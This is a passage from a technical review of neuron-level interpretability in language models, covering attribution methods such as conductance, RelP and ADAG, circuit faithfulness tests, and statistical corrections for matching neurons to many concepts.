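where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and ∂m/∂x_i is the gradient at that point on the line. Dhamdhere and colleagues extend the idea from inputs to neurons. Their measure, conductance, counts only the part of the effect that passes through the neuron:

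conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

To compute it, we split the line into small steps, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation, and add up the results. In the example, with a baseline of zero:

| x | h | Gradient of m | Gradient × change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
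| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1** |

The conductance is 1, which matches the effect of ablating the neuron.

The plain score can also be too high. Suppose m = max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1, so the output is 0.1. The gradient is 1, which gives a score of 1.1, eleven times the output. The conductance is 0.1, because the output changes only as h rises from 1 to 1.1. In general, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

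Results on a real network were less clear. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored the filters of an image classifier on 100 images and, for each image, ablated the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. The correlation with the resulting drop in the output was 0.92 for the plain score, 0.79 for conductance, and 0.07 for the activation alone. They argue that this test favours the plain score because ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

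Redundant neurons give that objection some force. If m = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) and both activations are 1, ablating either neuron leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are 0. Ablation and the plain score therefore both assign 0 to each neuron, although together the neurons produce the whole output. Conductance assigns each neuron 0.5. In a different test, Dhamdhere and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell five kinds of image apart using only the top five filters. Average accuracy was 69% with filters chosen by conductance and 57% with filters chosen by the plain score. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

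### RelP

Language models offer a more natural baseline than a black image, namely a second prompt. Replacing an activation with its value from that prompt, as Huang and colleagues did in their example with years, is called activation patching. Like ablation, it takes a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates the change from a single gradient instead:

change in m ≈ (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h

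where h′ is the activation on the second prompt. If h′ is zero, this is the plain score with its sign reversed, so it can fail in the same ways.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this formula but take the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The model first runs normally on the prompt. RelP then freezes certain quantities at the values they had in that run, which makes most of the nonlinear operations linear:

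| Operation | What it does | What RelP freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the residual stream by its size | The size |
| Swish | Multiplies z by 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | The factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) |
| Attention | Takes a weighted sum over earlier positions | The weights |
| Gate | Multiplies two products together | Nothing, but RelP halves the gradient |

Swish reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at z = −1.28. The gradient there is zero, so the plain score attributes none of the output to z. RelP freezes the factor at 0.22 and attributes −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28 to z, the correct amount.

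Halving the gradient at the gate prevents double counting. In an earlier example, a gated neuron had a gate product of 3 and an input product of 2, which gave an activation of 5.7. With the Swish factor frozen, multiplying each product by its gradient gives 5.7 each for the gate and the input, so their sum is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradients and assigns 2.86 to each. Without the halving, the attribution along a path would double at every gated MLP.

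RelP needs only one backward pass, compared with ten in a typical use of integrated gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. These figures describe a layer's whole output at each position, not single neurons.

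The advantage also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on a public benchmark for finding the parts of Llama 3.1 responsible for five kinds of task. It measures the average gap between the behaviour of the selected parts and that of the full model, so lower is better. RelP and a version of attribution patching both averaged 0.08. RelP did better on two tasks, worse on two and the same on one.

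Freezing the attention weights has a drawback too. A neuron may matter because it makes a later layer attend to a particular word, but RelP treats that choice of word as fixed, so it leaves out the neuron's effect on it.

### From one prompt to a concept

Each of these scores applies only to a particular prompt or pair of prompts. To find neurons that matter for a concept in general, we can score each neuron on many prompts and average the results. This takes a lot of compute if we score neurons by switching them off one at a time.

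Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, propose a cheap score for a single prediction:

importance = log p(w | r + h × w_out) − log p(w | r)

Here w is the predicted token and r is the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output. The method computes both probabilities by projecting these vectors directly onto the vocabulary. Setting the ten highest-scoring neurons to zero lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large, and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. Removing the ten most active neurons slightly raised that probability in both models, to 8.6% and 22.9%, so high activation alone is a poor indicator of a neuron's importance.

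This score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and nearly all the neurons it identifies are in later layers. Yu and Ananiadou call these value neurons. They also look for query neurons, which help activate the value neurons, by checking which earlier neurons' output vectors align best with a value neuron's input vector.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, build on this work but average the inputs before scoring anything:

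1. Run the model on 2,000 sentences about a concept and average the final layer's vectors over all tokens and sentences. The result is the concept vector.
2. Feed the concept vector into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token.
3. Switch off each neuron in turn and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of words related to the concept.

GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons, so testing each one on 2,000 sentences would take about 369 million runs. Testing each one on the concept vector instead takes 184,320 runs. This method assumes that the average represents the individual sentences well, which is doubtful in a nonlinear network. If a ReLU neuron's input is 3 on half the sentences and −3 on the other half, its average activation is 1.5, but its activation on the average input is 0. The concept vector also comes from the final layer, and the first layer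 doesn't normally receive such vectors.

In the main test, Kavuri and colleagues switched off ten neurons for hate speech and had the model predict the last token of ten hateful sentences. The correct token fell to between about 10,600th and 19,000th place among some 50,000 tokens. They present this as a success, but a drop that large could also mean the model had stopped working. The score used to select neurons counts any change to the listed words, so it would also select neurons that affect every word. The paper reports no comparison on unrelated text.

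The results for gender are more convincing because the score subtracts the effect on words for the other gender. Switching off 11 "male" neurons reduced the model's accuracy on biographies of men from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy on women rose from 95% to 99%. Switching off 11 "female" neurons reduced accuracy on women to 3% and left accuracy on men near 97%. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge that neurons found this way may link people to gendered pronouns and not just store stereotypes.

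### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues take the more usual approach of averaging scores over many prompts, and then test the highest-scoring neurons as a group. Their task has four kinds of unfinished sentence, and the model must choose the right form of the verb:

| Prompt | Correct verb | Changed prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
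| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of prompts to score the neurons and 40 new pairs to test the result. The measure m is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the other form. A circuit consists of the k highest-scoring units. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units, so a six-token prompt has over 2.7 million candidate units in Llama 3.1 8B.

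Two measures show how good a circuit is. For faithfulness, the team replaces every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and checks how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every unit has its average activation. Completeness uses the same formula but averages the units inside the circuit and leaves the rest intact. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so for this measure lower is better.

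Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with every unit set to its average value. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 2.2, the completeness is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3, so the other units can produce 30% of the behaviour without the circuit.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features, but Arora and colleagues point out that those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after multiplication by W_out. Using the activations before that multiplication gave the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier, which they attribute to the privileged basis. The arithmetic also helps explain the reduction. A single active neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, and that vector generally has 4,096 non-zero entries. A circuit can include the neuron as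 one unit but may need a great many output coordinates to represent the same contribution.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed this gap for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Results were similar for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Neurons also still outperformed output coordinates when the method used only the original prompts, without the changed versions, and measured each activation from zero.

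The connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team used RelP to score each connection by how much it contributes to the answer. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

### What this says about sparse autoencoders

Researchers often justify SAEs by saying that neurons are too entangled for circuit analysis. But SAEs need extra training and reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. On this task, they offered no clear gain in circuit size, even though circuits in most of the experiments could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit. A study that proposes a new kind of SAE should therefore compare it with MLP activations, as Arora and colleagues recommend.

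Results on a much smaller model seem to show the opposite. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested Pythia-70M on a similar agreement task and found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. They followed an earlier set-up that, judging by Arora and colleagues' account of previous work, treated MLP output coordinates as neurons. If so, the choice of unit could explain much of the difference in results, though the models also differ in size and design.

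The number of units in a circuit doesn't show whether a person can understand them. A neuron that responds to five unrelated things counts as one unit, and so does an SAE feature with one clear meaning. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". On the subject and the word after it, they mostly found middle-layer neurons that track whether the noun is singular or plural. On the last word, they found neurons in very late layers that track the form of the upcoming verb.

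Arora and colleagues could not interpret the neurons from the automatic descriptions alone. The top examples for neuron 4140 in layer 17 show that it responds positively to plural nouns in several languages, but the Transluce database describes its positive activations as words indicating qualities or categories. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Even a circuit of 200 such neurons takes considerable work to interpret, which Arora and colleagues list among their method's main limitations.

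### From Dallas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Other researchers had already traced these steps in Claude using learned features. Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions to look for the steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They used RelP to attribute the sum of the model's five highest logits and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it, except 12 that appeared in every circuit, whatever the task. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

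To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", they found a value that changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. They could also make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions by changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group, setting its activation between zero and twice its normal value.

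This is good evidence that individual neurons can play an understandable part in reasoning. The hand-picked neurons are only 9% of the 257, however, so this doesn't explain the whole circuit. The team also knew the groups from the earlier work on Claude, which may have influenced which neurons looked meaningful.

### Attribution profiles

Sorting neurons by hand is slow, and a description of what activates a neuron often gives little idea of its role. The influential neuron in "say a capital" has the description `the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals`, which omits that the neuron makes the model name a state capital.

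Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, replace the single score with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists for each neuron on each prompt:

input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂h/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate j = h × ∂(logit_j)/∂h

where x_i is the token's embedding. The input list shows which words in the prompt drove the neuron, however far back they are. The output list shows which of the model's likely answers the neuron made more or less probable. Both use RelP's gradients, so they include indirect effects through other layers but not effects on where the model attends.

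Distant words contribute a great deal to neuron activations. The team took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 passages that most activated each one, in both the positive and negative direction. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activation well only in the first three layers, and the share from nearby text fell in later layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. For each predicted token and each layer, the team found the neuron that contributed most to the prediction. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons were on an earlier token than the one making the prediction.

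Both results exclude the special token that marks the start of a text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. Transformers often attend to this token when no other token is relevant, so excluding it is reasonable, but the figures then describe only part of a late neuron's input. The results are still evidence against describing a neuron only from the words just before its peak activation.

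### Grouping neurons by their profiles

ADAG sorts neurons into groups automatically by comparing their profiles. For each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists, a, and of their output lists, b. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

It then averages the result over the prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. Here is how three imaginary neurons compare with neuron P:

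| Neuron | Input from "capital", "state", "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin", "Texas", "Houston" | a | b | Similarity to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | | | |
| Q | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| R | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| T | 0, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 0 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |

Neuron T responds to the same words as P but opposes its effect, so steering the two together would be pointless. Neuron R has the same effect as P but responds to different inputs. An ordinary average would give R a similarity to P of 0.55.

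Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then divides the neurons into a user-chosen number of groups so that the strongest similarities fall within groups. With 64 groups on the capitals questions, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% when the team applied k-means to the two lists joined end to end. The groups were also much more even in size than those from k-means. But their silhouette score was only 0.19 out of a possible 1, so many groups are not clearly separate.

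### Describing the groups

ADAG describes each group with the explainer and simulator method, once for its inputs and once for its outputs. For inputs, it uses Transluce's fine-tuned Llama models. For outputs, it uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as both explainer and simulator, and replaces activations with the group's effects on each likely answer. ADAG keeps the best-scoring description of each kind, and another model condenses the two into a short label.

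To check this step separately, the team applied it to eight groups that people had selected by hand for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information, and the simulators scored both sets:

| Group | Input, human | Input, automatic | Output, human | Output, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
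| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| **Mean** | **0.78** | **0.77** | **0.65** | **0.81** |

The automatic descriptions did about as well as the expert's for inputs and clearly better for outputs. But the automatic figure is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score the table reports. For outputs, the language model that made the predictions also wrote the automatic descriptions, so it may have predicted better from its own wording than from the expert's. The sample is also small, with only eight groups from one circuit.

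The team then ran the whole process on the capitals questions without human help and tested the groups by setting their activations to zero. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These effects resemble those of the hand-picked groups. Removing any one of the other 23 groups listed for this question changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 10 percentage points.

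Removing the same two kinds of group had less consistent effects on a question about Los Angeles. Without "capital city first token", the model again named the state, but without "Los Angeles California" it still gave "Sacramento" a probability of 89.1%. That label correctly describes what the neurons respond to, but the model evidently has other ways to get from the city to its state. Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to prompts that sometimes lead the model to give harmful advice, and found groups of neurons they could steer to make such advice more or less common.

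The short labels need some caution, because the paper's appendix has two lists of them for what appear to be the same 64 groups, and the lists don't always agree. Group 9 has similar labels, "Iowa Cedar Rapids" in one list and "Iowa geography" in the other. But group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other, where "not" means the group suppresses such answers. Someone who saw only the second label would think the group was about a single state.

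## Costs and statistical errors with thousands of concepts

A researcher studying a few neurons and a few concepts can store every measurement and check every match by hand. But a whole language model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a list of 10,000 concepts gives about 4.6 billion neuron-concept pairs. At that scale, storage limits what researchers can measure, and chance alone produces millions of apparent matches.

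### Storing the measurements

If the probing dataset has 10 million tokens, storing every activation at two bytes each takes about 9 terabytes. We can instead process the text in batches and keep two running sums for each neuron-concept pair, one of the neuron's activations on tokens with the concept and one of their squares. At four bytes per sum, this takes about 37 gigabytes. If we also keep both sums for each neuron over all tokens and count the tokens with each concept, we can calculate the difference in mean activation, its margin of error, and the correlation between neuron and concept. Computing the sums takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on the text, or less if the software skips labels that are zero.

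The sums don't preserve the shape of the distribution. Suppose one neuron activates at 0 on half the tokens with a concept and at 2 on the other half, while a second activates at 0.67 on 90% of these tokens and at 4 on the remaining 10%. Both have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2, so their sums are identical, although the second neuron may be responding to something much narrower than the concept. A histogram with 16 bins for each pair would reveal the difference but would take about 294 gigabytes.

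Metrics that rank activations, such as AUPRC, also need more than the sums. IoU needs an extra count for each neuron-concept pair and requires choosing the activation threshold before the run. Adding a concept later means running the model again, whereas with stored activations it would require only new labels. A reasonable compromise is to compute the sums for every pair, then store full activations for a shortlist of neurons, since 1,000 neurons take only 20 gigabytes.

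### Millions of false matches

A statistical test gives each neuron-concept pair a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated. Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 5%. If none of the 4.6 billion pairs were truly associated, they would still accept about 229 million.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false match below 5%. In our example, the corrected threshold is about 1 in 92 billion. A difference in mean activation must then be at least 6.8 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2 or so. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. A difference of a given size therefore needs about 12 times as many examples to pass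 the stricter threshold.

A less strict approach accepts some false matches but limits their share, known as the false discovery rate. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each a cut-off equal to its rank times the chosen rate, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value at or below its cut-off and accepts everything up to that point. Here are the five lowest p-values from ten tests, with a rate of 10%:

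| Rank | P-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

If the other five are also above their cut-offs, the procedure accepts the first four results, even though the third is above its own cut-off. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would accept only the first.

If a million of the 4.6 billion associations are real and strong, the 5% rule would accept them along with 229 million false ones. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would accept about 1.1 million pairs, of which about 110,000 would be false. But 10% is an average over all accepted pairs. If rare concepts account for 100,000 of them, nearly all of those could be false while the overall rate stays at 10%. The basic procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. A version that allows any kind of dependence would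 make each cut-off about 23 times smaller here.

With enough text, even a weak association can have a very low p-value. If a concept covers 10% of 10 million tokens, a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations is 9.5 standard errors from zero and passes even Bonferroni correction. At that sample size, almost every neuron may have a "significant" association with every common concept. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, therefore combine Benjamini–Hochberg with a minimum effect size. Their system looks for SAE features that are more active on one group of prompts, such as Spanish ones, than on the rest. A language model then screens the candidates that pass these statistical filters and keeps only 0.2–4% of them, rejecting the rest as irrelevant.

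These calculations also wrongly treat tokens as independent. A thousand tokens from one article about football provide much less evidence than a thousand from different articles. Comparing averages for whole documents would give a more accurate margin of error.

### Choosing the best of many

Picking the concept with the highest score overstates its association with the neuron. If a neuron is unrelated to all 10,000 concepts and the tests are independent, its best match will still score nearly 4 standard errors above zero on average. On new text, the expected association with that concept is zero.

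The remedy is to choose matches on one part of the data and test them on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this with SAE features from small Pythia models. It divides 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring the features and 20% for a final test. In one run, it also compares each feature with a control that is active about equally often. This helps because scores for rarely active features are noisier, so comparing them with ordinary features could mislead.

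The same effect can make a method look better than it is in an evaluation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a language model describe SAE features, revise each description up to four times, and rank all the versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if four revisions and one original are all equally good, a revision will come first 80% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that revision improves the descriptions.

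Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate in a different way. He creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features, but no link to the property of interest beyond what the real features explain. A classifier then predicts the property from the features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

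W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

A useless feature is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so the number of scores below −t estimates how many of those above t are false. For a rate of 10%, the method picks the lowest t for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features were above it, so at most 11 can have been at or below −0.158.

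Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also miss the threshold because its signal is weak. The 10% rate is only approximate because the knockoffs are designed for activations that follow bell curves, whereas SAE features are zero most of the time. The method also needs more examples than features, so he first reduced 32,768 features to 512.

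### Rare concepts

A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens will appear about 20 times in 2 million. The exact number is a matter of luck, and would usually be between 12 and 29. If a neuron is active on 10 of 20 occurrences, the 95% confidence interval for its true response rate runs from 27% to 73%. The table shows how frequency affects an estimate of mean activation from 2 million tokens, measured in standard deviations of the neuron's activation:

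| Frequency of the concept | Expected occurrences | Standard error | Smallest difference that passes Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.71 | 4.8 |

The table is too optimistic for rare concepts. It relies on averages following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for 20 activations from a neuron that is usually quiet but occasionally very active. A single activation 30 standard deviations above the mean would raise the average of the 20 by 1.5 standard deviations, enough to pass the threshold alone. Shuffling the concept labels many times gives p-values without this assumption, but estimating one as low as 1 in 92 billion would take at least 92 billion shuffles. The table is also too optimistic if the 20 occurrences come from just two or three documents.

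Some units rarely activate, too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* recorded the activations of a set of 131,000 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text. On average, 30% of a layer's features were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%, so a unit that looks dead on one dataset may activate on another.

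When a neuron is rarely active and a concept is rare, a single coincidence can look meaningful. If a neuron is active on 200 of 10 million tokens and an unrelated concept occurs on 100, we expect them to coincide on 0.002 tokens. Among 4.6 billion such pairs, about 9 million would coincide at least once.

The best solution is to search for more text that contains the concept. This improves the estimate of how the neuron responds to it, but makes the concept look much more common than it is. Any metric that depends on frequency, such as IoU, then needs reweighting.

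### How the dataset limits a match

Yan and colleagues calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value, the score we would get with unlimited text or images of the same kind. They draw on machine learning theory, because describing a neuron means searching many possible labels for one that fits it, much as training searches many possible networks for one that fits a set of labels. In both cases, a larger search is more likely to find something that fits the sample by luck.

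For accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree, the bound on this error is

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) )

where C is the number of concepts on the list, n the number of inputs, and δ the accepted risk that any of the C scores is off by more than r. With 10,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and a risk of 5%, r is 0.025. The chosen concept may score r too high and the best one r too low, so the true score of the chosen concept is at most 2r, or 0.05, below the best on the list.

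A longer list does little harm to this guarantee because C appears inside a logarithm. Covering all 4.6 billion pairs instead of the 10,000 for one neuron makes r only 1.4 times as large. The number of inputs matters much more, and for some metrics only certain inputs count. Here is r for one neuron and 2 million tokens if the neuron counts as active on 5% of them and the concept occurs on 20:

| Metric | Tokens that count | r |
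|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,000,000 | 0.002 |
| IoU | About 100,000 | 0.008 |
| Share of active tokens that have the concept | 100,000 | 0.008 |
| Share of the concept's tokens that activate the neuron | 20 | 0.57 |
| AUC | About 20 | 0.57 |

For the last two rows, 2r is greater than 1, so the guarantee is useless. IoU has a smaller possible error, but that error is still far larger than the neuron's IoU, which is only 20 / 100,000 = 0.0002 even if the neuron is active on all 20 tokens. Accuracy has the smallest error, but the sanity checks found that it hardly depends on whether the label is right when activations are rare.

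Yan and colleagues compared the metrics on artificial data, using a neuron active on 5% of inputs. Accuracy settled fastest, both for a concept found in 5% of inputs and for one found in 0.1%. For the rarer concept, AUC and the share of the concept's inputs that activate the neuron were much less reliable than IoU and the share of activating inputs that have the concept. In another simulation, where they chose the best of 1,000 concepts, the error shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, as theory predicts, so halving it takes four times as much data.

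They also ran CLIP-Dissect on real neurons from the image classifier ResNet-50, using between 100 and 50,000 images. One neuron was labeled "merchandising" and then "slogan" with the smaller samples, and "signage" with the larger ones. This is only an illustration, since nobody measured how often more images improved a label.

The guarantee assumes that inputs are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not fully independent. It also covers only one kind of data, and a BERT neuron's meaning can be clear on one dataset but disappear on another.

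### A set of candidate concepts

Even a large dataset may not settle which of two similar concepts fits better. Yan and colleagues therefore propose a method that reports several candidates:

1. Draw inputs at random from the probing dataset until the sample is as large as the original. The same input can appear more than once. This is called bootstrap resampling.
2. Find the neuron's best concept on this sample.
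3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to the set until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "dog" wins 70 times, "puppy" 20, "wolf" 6 and "fox" 4, the set contains the first three. The set is larger when a neuron's label is unstable than when one concept dominates.

The team applied this to three image models. The table gives the average share of runs that the most frequent concept won, and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs:

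| Method | Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Top concept's share | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Network Dissection | Concepts needed | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Top concept's share | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Concepts needed | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable on two models and much less stable on the third, so neither method is reliably better. A stable label can still be wrong, because resampling repeats any bias in the data or the metric.

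Resampling takes little compute because all 100 runs reuse the same activations. With CLIP-Dissect and 1,198 concepts, recording the activations took 212 seconds and the 100 runs took 65. With 20,000 concepts, the runs took 349 seconds, longer than the 278 seconds spent recording activations.

Yan and colleagues also prove a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. It depends on p, an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong one. The formula in their main text (the appendix swaps p and 1 − p) gives a minimum of 95% for a set that covers 95 of 100 runs if p is 2%, but only 44% if p is 5%.

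The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some margin. With accuracy as the metric and 10,000 concepts, getting p down to 2% takes about 11,000 inputs if the margin is 0.05, but about 276,000 if it is 0.01. If the list contains two synonyms, the margin is close to zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse one dataset. If the wrong concept scores highest on that dataset, it will also score highest in most of the runs. The stated coverage is therefore best treated as approximate, though the set is still useful as a warning that a label is unstable.

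### Where concept lists come from

Sources of existing concept lists include labelled image collections such as Broden, lexical databases such as WordNet, and plain vocabularies such as the 20,000 English words in the timing test above. A vocabulary is easy to obtain, but many of its words don't name anything visible. CLIP-Dissect, for example, described some ResNet-50 neurons with "fostering" and "bibliographic", whereas Network Dissection tended to give concrete concepts. But CLIP-Dissect also found "birding" for one neuron where Network Dissection missed it.

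Labelling tokens is harder than listing concepts, because 10,000 concepts and 10 million tokens require 100 billion labels, which only software can provide. Labelling errors matter most for rare concepts. If a labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of tokens, a concept with 20 true occurrences in 2 million tokens also gets about 2,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the labelled tokens then have the concept, so a neuron's average activation on those tokens is almost no evidence of how it responds to the concept.

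### Concepts that overlap or occur together

A long list contains many concepts that overlap, such as "dog" and "mammal", and many that occur together, such as football and match scores. Take a neuron that has an activation of 1 on any text about football and 0 on everything else:

| Kind of token | Tokens per 10,000 | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Football, with a match score | 60 | 1 |
| Football, without one | 40 | 1 |
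| Other sport, with a match score | 20 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9,880 | 0 |

The neuron's average activation is 0.75 on tokens with a match score and 0.004 on the rest, so it appears to respond strongly to scores. More data or a stricter threshold won't correct this impression, because scores and high activation really do occur together. We have to compare football texts with and without scores to see that scores make no difference to the neuron.

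Making such comparisons for every pair of concepts is impractical, because 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs. Linear regression takes less computation. It models each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of all the concept labels. In the example, "football" gets a weight of 1 and "match score" a weight of 0. The regression uses the running sums we already have and a table of how often each pair of concepts occurs together, which takes only about 400 megabytes. It assumes that the effects of concepts add up, so it can miss a neuron that activates only when two concepts occur together.

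Regression also becomes unstable when two labels apply to almost the same tokens. With "dog" and "canine", for example, weights of 5 and −4 may fit the data nearly as well as 1 and 0. Such concepts should be merged or reported as a group.

### Testing groups of neurons from the top down

Neurons overlap in the same way. If two neurons carry almost the same information, a test of what each adds to the rest of the layer may find nothing, even though the two matter together. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) proposes testing whole groups first. The method arranges the units of a layer in a tree, with the whole layer at the top, single units at the bottom, and strongly correlated units close together. It starts with the whole layer and tests smaller groups only within groups that pass.

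To correct for the number of tests, the method multiplies each group's p-value by the number of units in the layer divided by the number in the group. Here is an invented layer of eight neurons with a 5% level:

| Group | P-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | Passes |
| 1–4 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.008 | Passes |
| 5–8 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | Fails |
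| 1–2 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.02 | Passes |
| 3–4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | Fails |
| 1 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.24 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.32 | Fails |

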